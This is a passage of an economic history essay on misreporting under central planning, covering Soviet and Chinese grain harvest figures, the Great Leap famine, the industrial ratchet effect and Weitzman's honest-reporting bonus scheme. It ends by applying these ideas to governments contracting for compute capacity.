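| Machine-tractor stations and village councils | 8.3 |
| District land departments | 9.1 |
| Regional branches of the state commission | 9.9 |
| Central State Commission in Moscow | 9.8 |
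| Central State Commission, final figure | 9.4 |
| Results of large-scale threshing | 7.7 |

The farms' estimate was the closest to the actual harvest, although bad weather after mid-August had reduced the crop. Robert Eikhe, the region's party leader, then asked Moscow to lower its figure from 9.8 to 9.3, admitting that 9.3 was the highest possible yield and that agricultural officials considered even that too high. Moscow settled on 9.4. Il’inykh calls this political bargaining, in which neither side was trying to find the true harvest.

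The effect on a farm could be severe. Suppose a farm with 1,000 hectares owed 2.5 centners per hectare in compulsory deliveries and 15 percent of its official yield to the tractor station. At an official yield of 9.4 centners per hectare, officials would credit it with 940 tonnes and collect 391, leaving 549 on paper. If the farm threshed only 770 tonnes, it would have 379 left for seed, fodder and food, but an official looking at the records would see no reason to send help.

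The official national harvest for 1933 was 89.8 million tonnes, which the government newspaper *Izvestia* celebrated as a record, according to TIME. *Russia's Harvest*, a 1934 newspaper report, explains that this total was the biological yield minus 10 percent, which implies an original estimate of about 100 million tonnes. Nikolai Osinsky, who headed the statistical service, refused to use the barn yield because it would mean accepting "outrageous and inadmissibly high losses". His approach made sense for judging how well farms harvested, but it overstated the grain available to eat.

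After Stalin's death, Soviet statisticians recalculated the harvests from 1933 onwards by barn weight. Their figure for 1933 was about 68 million tonnes, so the original total had been almost a third too high. Wheatcroft (1981) notes that the Soviet Union came to accept that the biological yield had distorted its data until the early 1950s. The statisticians did not change the totals for earlier years because, officially, those already measured grain in the barn, but some historians think they were also too high.

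Attempts to improve the method ran into the same political pressure. In 1934 the commission began subtracting only the losses it considered technically unavoidable, which were 3 to 4 percent for fields cut by combine. In December 1935 the Politburo, the party's top body, condemned even this as arbitrarily lowering the harvest figures, and in 1937 the government abolished the commission. Under new rules in 1939, all lost grain counted as part of the crop. In December 1942 the leadership banned the collection of figures on how much grain collective farms had actually threshed, saying that they distorted the harvest.

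### Who gained from a false figure

Farms that reported good crops received higher quotas and often extra demands afterwards, so farms had a strong reason to report low figures. Soviet factories had a similar reason to hide what they could produce, known as the ratchet effect. Moscow knew this and expected local offices to raise the farms' figures. Of 73 district land departments in Western Siberia that had reported by August 1933, 61 raised the figures, nine left them unchanged and three lowered them.

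A district leader who promised a large delivery and achieved it could expect promotion. But the leader was also responsible for the district's seed supply, and could be charged with sabotage for missing a quota. Passing on the farms' figures unchanged was risky too, since superiors might see it as siding with the peasants. Il'inykh concludes that leaders often had to choose between correcting the figures by a large amount and correcting them by a moderate one.

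Ideology also affected the numbers, since officials were supposed to believe that collective farms outperformed private ones. In August 1930 local reporters in one district near Novosibirsk rated the wheat on both kinds of farm at 2.5 points out of 5. The district commission raised the ratings to 4 for the collective farms and 3.5 for the private ones.

Officials can correct for an expected lie only if they know how large it is. If farms typically hide a tenth of their crop, an office that adds a ninth to each report will be right on average. But a farm that reports honestly will then owe more than its share, and will learn to hide a tenth too by the next year. Soviet officials had little reliable evidence of how much farms hid, so their corrections were mostly guesses, and several offices might correct for the same suspected lie, one after another.

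### China's unified purchase and sale

China began with a milder version. In 1953 the government made itself the only legal large-scale buyer and seller of grain, under a policy it called "unified purchase and sale". Peasants had to sell a quota to the state at a price the state set, private merchants could no longer trade in grain, and city residents bought their rations from state shops. Stone's *Relative Prices in the People's Republic of China* treats the low farm prices as a tax on the countryside, which a government can impose without calling it a tax if it is the only buyer.

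In 1955, after peasants complained that the state had taken too much, the Chinese government promised to fix production, purchase and sales quotas in advance. Households with a surplus would sell 80 to 90 percent of it to the state. If the state needed more because of a disaster elsewhere, it could take no more than 40 percent of the extra grain from a bumper harvest. A village could therefore work out roughly how much of the grain from its extra effort it would keep.

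In October 1957 new rules allowed officials to exceed the 40 percent limit in "special cases". The next spring officials introduced purchase contracts with the farm cooperatives. These contracts counted the planned increase in output as part of the surplus, but they were meant to reassure peasants, because the state could not ask for more once it had signed. One cooperative in Zhejiang province kept its target at 730 catties per *mu* until it had signed, and then raised it to 1,291. (A catty is half a kilogram, and there are 15 *mu* in a hectare.) Its members evidently understood that the state could take more of their grain if they set an ambitious target before signing.

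### Two opposite errors at once

The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid growth, began in 1958. The government merged cooperatives into huge communes and pressed rural officials to promise record crops. Officials competed to announce the highest yields, and anyone who doubted the claims risked being labelled a "rightist". In December the government put the 1958 harvest at 375 million tonnes, almost double that of 1957. Checks the following spring reduced the figure to 250 million, and another in 1961 reduced it to 200 million.

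Villages meanwhile hid grain from the officials above them. In early 1959 Mao said that production teams almost everywhere were concealing part of their output. Peasants dug secret cellars, posted guards, and ate turnips by day and rice by night. He thought they were mainly resisting the communes, which were taking local grain and property for their own projects. He acknowledged that some also feared higher state quotas. By his account, communes in Henan left peasants only 30 percent of their income, so the peasants had to hide another 15 percent to live.

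The two errors affected different decisions, so they did not cancel out. The inflated totals persuaded leaders that grain was plentiful, so they set high quotas and let the urban population grow by about 30 million. Chen Yun, the party's leading economic planner, calculated that feeding the newcomers took 6 million tonnes of grain a year. The state's net purchases in the mid-1950s had been 19 to 25 million tonnes. The hidden grain gave the same leaders a reason to disbelieve villages that reported having none left.

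The distribution plan for Lushan county in Henan, published in September 1958, shows how a larger quota could look harmless. It listed the county's harvest as 217 million catties in 1957 and 2,217 million in 1958, while state procurement would only double, from 33 million to 66 million. On these figures the state's share was falling from 15 percent to 3 percent, and the plan's author was mainly worried about how to store the surplus. If the harvest had actually stayed the same, the state's share would have risen to 30 percent.

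Nationally, the state's share rose as the harvest fell. In the table below, the gross share includes grain that the state later sold back to villages, and Bernstein's figures for it cover the whole country. The net share excludes these resales and comes from *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), which covers 19 provinces.

| Year | Harvest leaders believed in (million tonnes) | Later verified harvest (million tonnes) | Gross share taken | Net share taken, 19 provinces |
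|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | about 195 | 195 | 28% | 15% |
| 1958 | 375, then 250 | 200 | 31% | 19% |
| 1959 | 270 | 170 | 45% | 24% |
| 1960 | between 185 and 250 | 143.5 | 39% | 19% |

China's 1959 procurement campaign was unusually fast. Heilongjiang, Jilin and Guangdong provinces finished in 15 to 20 days, which left little time to check whether villages still had enough to eat. New rules also put the state's quota ahead of rations, seed and fodder.

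That summer, Mao had told a party conference at Lushan that the limits of 1955 would probably have to return. Then the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap. Mao took this as an attack and launched a new campaign against rightists, and the proposal for limits lapsed. Peng lost his post for criticising the Leap, which gave county officials even less reason to report bad harvests.

Estimates of deaths in China's famine of 1959 to 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Most victims were rural, and mortality peaked in early 1960, when villages had used up what remained of the 1959 harvest. State Chairman Liu Shaoqi said during a 1961 visit to his home province that leaders had heard reports of fantastic yields and "knew only how to procure more grain".

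### When a quota cannot change with the harvest

Meng and colleagues argue that false reports alone cannot explain who starved. They calculate that after procurement in 1959 the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person a day, almost three times the 804 they consider necessary to prevent mass deaths. This average depends on official figures, though the government corrected them after Mao's death. If it is roughly right, the famine must have happened because food was distributed very unequally between places.

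"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" reports that in ordinary years, provinces that grew more grain per person had about the same mortality as others. During the famine, with population held constant, a province with 10 percent more grain had about 1.4 percent more deaths.

Inflated reports could have falsely produced this pattern, so Meng and colleagues did not rely on the official harvest figures. They estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, using the relationship between those factors and output in years outside the Leap. They then compared 511 counties by the number of people born in each year who were still alive in the 1990 census. Counties with better growing conditions had fewer survivors born in the famine years, even compared with others in the same province.

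Their explanation is a procurement rule that took more from productive places and could not adjust to the current crop. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so the government based quotas on output from two or more years earlier. They illustrate the result with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tonnes of food. One year in five, the harvest is 20 percent smaller. The state sets a quota from the expected harvest so that, on average, everyone has the same amount:

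| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 | receives 134 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left in a poor year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the poor year the country has 336 tonnes of grain and needs only 300. Even though nobody in the example has lied, the more productive region goes hungry because it lost 50 tonnes of its harvest and still owes 106.

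To test this on real data, Meng and colleagues projected the harvest the government would have expected in each province and subtracted their estimate of the actual harvest. Mortality was higher where this gap was larger. In the famine years, each extra kilogram of gap per person was associated with about 0.7 kilograms less food left in the countryside. They then compared the deaths their model predicts from the actual gaps with those it predicts if quotas had matched the harvests. By what they call a rough calculation, the inflexible rule explains 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths.

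An advantage of a fixed quota is that the region gains nothing this year by lying, because the state will take 106 tonnes whatever the region reports this year. Meng and colleagues think this may be one reason the government kept the system. But the quota doesn't change in response to true reports either, and the state learns of a crop failure too late.

### Officials' careers

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, look instead at provincial leaders. Some were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were alternate members, who had no vote. Promotion to full membership brought much greater power and privileges. Full members had less to strive for, because very few could enter the Politburo, the next step up.

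Kung and Chen found that during China's Great Leap famine, excessive grain procurement was about 3 percent higher in provinces run by alternate members of the Central Committee than in those run by full members. This difference was associated with about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. In their analysis, political rank explains about 17 percent of the excess death rate.

Alternate members might have differed from full members in other ways, such as already being more radical. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, therefore compared leaders ranked just above and just below the cut-off for full membership, who were likely to be similar in other respects. The difference in grain procurement between them was three times the average difference between alternate and full members. This strengthens the case for ambition as the explanation, though mainly for leaders close to promotion.

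### The disagreement over causes

The Chinese government long attributed the famine mainly to natural disasters. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) attributes 16 percent of the fall in grain output to weather, 29 percent to moving labour and other resources out of farming, and 17.5 percent to the communes' wasteful dining halls. It attributes the largest share, 52 percent, to excessive procurement, which it argues left peasants too weak to work the next crop. Greater use of fertiliser, machinery and similar inputs offset 16 percent of the fall.

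These percentages can't be added to those for deaths, because something that shrank the harvest did not necessarily affect who went without food. The two studies are also consistent only if hunger was very uneven. Meng and colleagues' average of 2,330 calories is above the 1,870 they allow for heavy labour, so the average peasant should have been strong enough to work.

Bernstein disagrees with Meng and colleagues about how the quotas were set. Bernstein argues that procurement rose because leaders acted on that year's inflated harvest reports, whereas Meng and colleagues mainly blame quotas based on past harvests. Meng and colleagues' own data suggest that past harvests do not fully explain the increase. Net procurement in the 19 provinces rose by almost half between 1957 and 1959, but national output had grown by only 6 percent between 1955 and 1957, little faster than the population. Exaggerated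 harvest reports are the most likely explanation for the rest, and Meng and colleagues accept that exaggeration could have made the problem worse.

They found much less support for the idea that zeal explained which provinces suffered most. If anything, productive provinces pursued the Leap's policies less zealously than others, and controlling for zeal hardly changed the link between productivity and deaths.

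Bernstein also argues that the two famines differed in intent, because Soviet leaders squeezed the peasants deliberately while Chinese leaders misjudged how much grain there was. The Chinese leaders still bear some blame for that mistake, because they had punished the people who could have corrected them.

The government began to retreat in late 1960. It sent workers back to the villages, and in 1961 it began importing grain and released large reserves. Net procurement fell to about 10 percent of output by 1965. The rule remained inflexible, but a quota of 10 percent leaves much more room for error than one of 24 percent.

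### The contracts of 1985

After Mao's death, China returned farming to households and raised the prices it paid for grain. From 1979 a farmer received one price for quota grain and 50 percent more for grain sold to the state above the quota. The harvest reached a record 407 million tonnes in 1984. The state had promised to buy the extra grain and ran short of money and storage.

In 1985 the government abolished the compulsory quotas and offered purchase contracts instead. Farmers would agree before planting to sell a certain amount, and could sell the rest on the market. The state paid the old quota price for 30 percent of the contracted grain and the higher price for 70 percent. If the quota price is 1, the contract price was

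0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35.

This raised the price for farmers who had sold mostly quota grain but cut it for the most productive farmers, who had received 1.5 for each additional tonne. Partly as a result, farmers planted less grain, and the 1985 harvest fell by about 7 percent.

Market prices then rose above the contract price, and farmers became reluctant to sign or deliver. In an illustrative case, a household has a contract to sell 1,000 kilograms of grain at 0.35 yuan per kilogram. If the market price is 0.50 yuan, honoring the contract costs the household 150 yuan. If the market price falls to 0.30 yuan, the contract earns it an extra 50 yuan, and farmers are eager to sign. A voluntary contract at a fixed price therefore brings the state too much grain in a glut and too little in a shortage.

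### When the quota acts as a tax

China's government made the contracts compulsory instead of raising its price to match the market, because it was selling grain cheaply to city residents and would have had to pay the difference. From 1986 it described the contracts as a duty to the state as well as an agreement. Village officials divided the required amount among households, often according to their land, and some local governments closed the grain markets until farmers had delivered. In 1987 the government began to offer cheap fertiliser, diesel and advance payments in return for contracted grain, though these did not always arrive.

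A compulsory quota need not discourage production if farmers can sell the rest freely. A household's income from grain is

contract price × quota + market price × (harvest − quota) − costs.

If the quota does not depend on the harvest, each extra kilogram earns the market price. The household in the example loses 150 yuan whether it grows 2,000 kilograms or 3,000, so the quota acts like a fixed tax and does not reduce the reward for extra effort. This advantage disappears if officials raise the following year's quota after a good harvest.

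Sicular (1988), in *Plan and Market in China's Agricultural Commerce*, modeled a system that combines state quotas with markets. She concluded that the two can last side by side, and that the combination can be efficient and distribute income in desirable ways. But markets limit which plans the state can sustain. A farmer has little reason to hide grain from the state to gain 0.02 yuan a kilogram, but a good reason if the market pays twice the contract price. The state then has to spend more on enforcement, raise its price or accept a smaller quota.

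Open markets also made false harvest figures less dangerous. A family with money could buy food if the quota took too much, and officials could detect a shortage from a sharp rise in the local price even if no village reported one. In 1959 officials lacked this information because the state had banned the trade.

The compulsory purchases continued under the name of contracts until 1990, when the government renamed them "state fixed purchase".

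## Production targets and supply contracts in Soviet industry

Soviet factories had much the same problem as farms, because the state based its demands partly on what each factory reported. Factories also depended on the state for materials. After central planning began in 1928, officials set each factory's output and increasingly chose its suppliers and customers.

### From a request to a signed contract

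*Plan and Contract in the Domestic and Foreign Trade of the U.S.S.R* (Dore, 1980) describes how factories obtained supplies, mostly under the rules of the early 1960s. Suppose a tractor factory wants 1,000 tonnes of sheet steel for the coming year. It applies to the agency above it, which corrects the request and passes it to a ministry, which sends it on to Gosplan, the State Planning Commission. Once the government has approved the national plan, allocations come back down the chain, and the factory learns that it is allowed 800 tonnes.

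The allocation does not yet entitle the factory to any steel. The factory first tells the agency which grades and quantities it needs. The agency's sales department then sends an order to a particular mill, and the mill and the factory have to sign a contract. They cannot choose other partners, and they cannot change or cancel the order even if both want to.

Supply contracts mostly repeated the plan, so the government twice tried to do without them. A 1918 decree required factories to hand their output to state agencies, which settled accounts by bookkeeping entries, and within a few years the exchange of goods had broken down. According to *Legal Contract Enforcement in the Soviet Economy* (Belova, 2003), officials again assumed between 1928 and 1930 that factories would carry out the plan without contracts. By 1931 that attempt had also failed, and banks began to ask for an approved contract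 before lending money.

Contracts were necessary because Gosplan planned in totals and did not want to decide which mill would send which sheets in which week. Each year the government ran a "contract campaign", in which factories turned their quotas into agreements. Suppliers often refused to negotiate until they knew their own targets, which could arrive late. In 1935 the delays were so long that the government extended the campaign.

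### The ratchet effect

Planners knew less than managers about what a factory could make, so they based its targets on past output. The economist Joseph Berliner called this practice the "ratchet principle" in 1957, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. The ratchet effect is the resulting tendency of managers to hide capacity, because good performance now brings a higher target later.

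Suppose a factory can make 1,000 pumps a year and has a target of 900. Its manager gets 100 roubles for meeting the target, 1 rouble for each pump above it and nothing for missing it. Planners set the next target 5 percent above this year's output, and they never lower a target. The manager expects to move to another job after two years.

| | Makes all 1,000 pumps in year one | Makes only 900 in year one |
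|---|---|---|
| Bonus in year one | 200 | 100 |
| Target in year two | 1,050 | 945 |
| Bonus in year two, with 1,000 pumps | 0 | 155 |
| Total bonus | 200 | 255 |

The manager earns 55 roubles more by hiding a tenth of the factory's capacity in the first year, and the country gets 100 fewer pumps.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed the same choice over many years. Suppose planners raise each target by a fraction *r* of the amount by which output exceeded the last one, and lower it in the same way after a shortfall. The manager discounts future income at a rate *i* per year. Wang (1993), in *Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems*, sets out the result, in which an extra unit with a bonus of *b* is really worth only

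*b* ÷ (1 + *r* ÷ *i*).

If *r* is 0.3 and *i* is 10 percent, a bonus of 1 rouble for an extra pump is worth 25 kopeks to the manager. The pump raises next year's target by 0.3 of a pump, the following year's by 0.21 and so on, and the bonuses lost as a result have a present value of 75 kopeks. A manager who cares little about the future, perhaps because a transfer is likely, will hold back less.

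### Spare capacity, false accounts and fixers

Former Soviet citizens who had worked in industry told Berliner in interviews that managers kept a "safety factor", a margin of capacity and materials that the planners did not know about. Managers asked for more material than they needed, as American agencies did with steel during the war, and they hoarded what they received because the next delivery might not come. The hoarding made supplies scarcer, which gave other managers more reason to hoard.

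Factories also employed fixers, known as *tolkachi* or "pushers", who travelled to suppliers and ministries to speed up deliveries. They relied on personal connections, favours and sometimes gifts. A fixer could help one factory get its steel on time, but often by delaying another factory's delivery.

When hidden reserves ran out, a manager could falsify the accounts. A factory that was 50 tractors short at the end of the month could report the missing tractors as finished and build them early the next month. The economic historian Mark Harrison studied Communist Party investigations of accounting fraud between 1943 and 1962 and concluded that false reports of output were apparently widespread in some industries and periods. The investigators' files cover the managers they caught, so they are poor evidence of how common the practice was overall.

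Managers could also cheat by raising prices. Planners often set targets by the value of output, and Belova cites Harrison's finding that producers inflated their prices to reach the planned value with less work. In 1935, a wool trust broke a government decree by ordering its supply depots to raise contract prices by an average of 60 percent.

Managers therefore had reason to understate what their factories could produce when they had spare capacity, and to overstate what they had produced when they were about to miss a target. A planner who saw a report of 101 percent could not tell whether the factory had spare capacity or had fallen short of its target.

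### Why contracts did not secure deliveries

A factory that did not receive its steel could take the mill to State Arbitrazh, a system of economic tribunals under the government. If both belonged to the same ministry, the ministry's own tribunal heard the case. State Arbitrazh could also take up a case itself or hear one the government referred to it. Under the 1963 rules, a factory had a month after the breach to bring its claim.

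The procedure was fast and cheap. Belova reports that in 1933 the standard fee was 2 percent of a small claim and 0.1 percent of a claim above 10 million roubles. From 1934 to 1936, their busiest years before the war, the tribunals resolved about 95 percent of the cases they received each year. The State Bank could enforce their decisions by freezing the supplier's account or moving money from it to the customer's.

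But compensation was a poor substitute for steel, because a Soviet factory needed a new allocation before another mill would supply it. In a market, the customer could have used the money to buy from another seller. Dore notes that the tribunals almost always ordered the supplier to deliver as well as pay. A mill that had not made enough steel could obey only by delivering less to another customer.

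The enterprise paid the penalty for breaking a supply contract, while the manager's bonus depended mainly on meeting the output target. If thick plate would meet the tonnage target, a mill manager might roll it instead of the thin sheet a tractor factory had ordered, and let the mill pay the factory's claim.

Many customers did not claim what suppliers owed them. The plan had assigned the tractor factory to that mill, and the factory would need the mill again next quarter. A manager who had received 700 of 800 tonnes might send a fixer for the rest rather than anger the factory's only supplier. Some managers also had accounts and stocks that they did not want a tribunal to examine.

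Belova's figures complicate this picture because they show that the tribunals were busy. The light industry tribunal heard 14,410 cases in ten months of 1936, and ministries began to penalise trivial claims. But disputes over prices and unpaid bills made up more than 60 percent of all cases between 1932 and 1934. Suppliers are the ones who sue over unpaid bills, so a large caseload does not show that customers were suing for missing goods.

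Customers also had no effective claim against the officials who caused many of the shortages. In a 1935 report, State Arbitrazh complained that mistakes by distribution organisations sometimes closed a whole series of factories, and that nobody answered to the customers for them. In 1934, the tribunals had proposed a rule that let an enterprise sue the trust or ministry above it, but officials did not apply it.

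From the incomplete surviving records, Belova finds that the tribunals heard more cases when enterprises had more independence, such as in the mid-1960s, and fewer when the centre tightened its control. This makes sense because a court can hold a supplier responsible only for decisions it was free to make.

### A bonus for an accurate promise

In 1971 the Soviet government began to introduce a bonus system that was meant to make managers report honestly. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, showed why it could work. The manager promises a quantity before the year begins, and three rates then determine the bonus:

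- *b* for each unit promised
- *a* for each unit delivered above the promise
- a loss of *c* for each unit short of the promise.

The rates must satisfy *a* < *b* < *c*. Suppose *a* is 1 rouble, *b* is 2 and *c* is 5, and the manager knows that the factory can deliver 900 units:

| Promise | Payment for the promise | Adjustment for the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,600 | +100 for 100 units above | 1,700 |
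| 900 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | −500 for 100 units short | 1,500 |

The manager earns the most by promising exactly what the factory can make. Each unit delivered beyond the promise earns 1 rouble instead of 2. Each unit promised but not delivered earns 2 roubles and costs 5, a net loss of 3. The planners do not have to know what the factory can make, as long as they can count what it delivers.

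The scheme improves on an ordinary bonus for beating a target, under which a manager always wants the target to be low. It also helps planners know in advance how many pumps are coming, which a simple payment per unit does not. They need to know this because the factories that use the pumps must plan too, and an unexpected surplus may be worth very little.

### When the manager is unsure

Few managers know exactly what their factory will deliver. If the manager promises one more unit and the factory falls short, the promise costs *c* − *b*. If the factory delivers it, the manager gains *b* − *a*. The best promise balances the two, which happens when the chance of falling short is

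(*b* − *a*) ÷ (*c* − *a*).

With the rates above, the chance that output falls short of the promise is (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or one in four. If output is equally likely to be anywhere between 800 and 1,000, the manager will promise 850, although the average is 900. Planners who read 850 as a forecast of average output will be wrong, but they can work out from the rates how to interpret it. If they lower *c* to 3, the chance becomes one in two and the manager will promise 900.

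This calculation assumes that the manager cares only about the average bonus. A cautious manager will promise less, and planners who don't know how cautious the manager is can't predict how much less. Soviet rules required *c* to be at least 30 percent above *b* and *a* to be at least 30 percent below *b*. Weitzman found no evidence that officials had seriously analysed which rates would suit which industry.

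### When the report has other consequences

The arithmetic works only if the promise affects nothing except this year's bonus. In practice, planners needed a starting point, so they gave each factory a tentative target with a basic bonus attached, and *b* applied to the difference between the promise and that target. With a tentative target of 800 and a basic bonus of 100 roubles, a manager who promises and delivers 900 earns 300 roubles, while one who promises 800 and delivers 900 earns 200.

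If planners then use this year's promise as next year's tentative target, managers again earn more by understating what they can make. The honest manager starts the second year at 900 and earns only the basic 100, for a total of 400. The manager who understated starts again at 800, promises 900 in the second year and earns 300, for a total of 500. Planners could base the new target on output instead, but then managers would again have a reason to make fewer pumps.

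The Soviet reform tried to solve this by fixing the targets and rates for five years. This only delayed the problem, because a manager in the fourth or fifth year still knew that officials would soon draw up the next plan.

In *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model*, Holmstrom (1982) challenged the idea that planners should simply stop revising targets. According to Wang, Holmstrom argued that the ratchet could be useful if planners also adjusted the other terms. In the example, they could raise the tentative target from 800 to 900 and the basic bonus by 200 roubles. A manager who promised 900 would then still earn 300, so an honest report would carry no penalty.

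The manager has to believe that the planners will make that adjustment. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, doubt that planners can usually commit to this. A new official may ignore a predecessor's promise, rules for many factories over many years take a lot of work to write, and the planners may learn something that makes the old terms seem unwise.

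They therefore modelled a planner who cannot make a binding promise and a firm whose productivity only the firm knows. A productive firm gains by passing itself off as unproductive, because it will face easier terms later. In the simpler cases, the planner should pay a higher bonus per unit at first than would be best if the arrangement lasted only one year, so that hiding costs the firm more. Sometimes the planner does better still by setting terms so strict that an unproductive firm stops producing for a year, which shows the planner that it is unproductive. Using this method to learn a data centre's capacity would be drastic, since the data centre might supply nothing for a year.

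Managers also have a reason to lie if planners use their promises to allocate resources. Suppose new machines would let the factory make 1,100 units instead of 900, while a rival could make 240 more with them. To win the machines, the manager claims that the factory would make 1,150. It then delivers 1,100, and the manager earns 2 × 1,150 − 5 × 50, or 2,050 roubles. With an honest report, the manager would have lost the machines and earned 1,800. The country loses 40 units because the machines did not go to the rival.

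Miller and Murrell (1984), in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, concluded that planners can no longer find an optimal bonus of this kind once they care about how the scheme distributes income among managers.

Soviet managers do not seem to have responded much to the new scheme. Wang cites a 1979 observation that they mostly accepted the planners' tentative targets. Promising more meant more work and risk, and promising less could damage a manager's career. Planners may also have raised the tentative targets beforehand to keep bonuses down.

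### What a regulator would need to know

A government could offer compute providers the same deal for chip-hours instead of pumps. It would need to know several things, starting with what the capacity is worth to it, but not how much capacity a provider has installed. Weitzman's rule is that *b* should reflect the value of an expected unit, *a* the value of an unexpected one, and *c* the cost of falling short. For a ministry that needs 16,000 connected chips, another 500 may be useless, but a shortfall of 500 could stop the job. The ministry might set *a* at zero, *b* at $2 and *c* at $20, and the provider would then choose a promise with a 10 percent chance of falling short.

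The regulator would also need to know the market price. A Soviet manager had few legal buyers for hidden pumps, but a provider can rent its chips to other customers. If those customers pay $2.50 per chip-hour and the government pays $2, the provider loses 50 cents on each hour it delivers and will promise nothing. The government could require a minimum promise, but to set a reasonable minimum it would have to know the provider's capacity, which is what the scheme was supposed to reveal.

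How often the government calls on the chips matters as much as the rates. A Soviet factory delivered all year, whereas a computing reserve might stand unused for months, and a promise that nobody tests is free money. If the provider receives *b* every month but pays for a shortfall only in the fraction *t* of months when officials call on the capacity, false promises lose money only if

*t* × *c* > *b*.

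If *b* is $2 and there is one test every ten months, the penalty has to be more than $20. Officials would have to choose the test dates themselves and give little notice, because otherwise the provider could borrow chips for the day.

The promise would also have to count only deliverable capacity. Otherwise, a provider could meet it with unsuitable chips, as a Soviet mill could meet a tonnage target with the wrong sheets. A separate promise for each type of chip would be more accurate, but the regulator would then need a set of rates for each type.

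Paying for every promised chip-hour would be expensive, since much of the money would go to large providers for capacity they already had. The government could save money by paying only for promises above a baseline, but taking that baseline from last year's reports would bring back the ratchet. It could instead fix the baseline in a multi-year contract or use outside evidence such as chip sales.

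Competition might help too. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment modelled on employers and workers. The ratchet effect was strong without competition and nearly disappeared with it, whether the market favoured employers or workers. A compute provider with a voluntary contract has similar protection if it can sell its capacity to another buyer, because a government that exploited an honest report would risk losing the supplier. A provider with a legal duty to supply the government does not have that protection.
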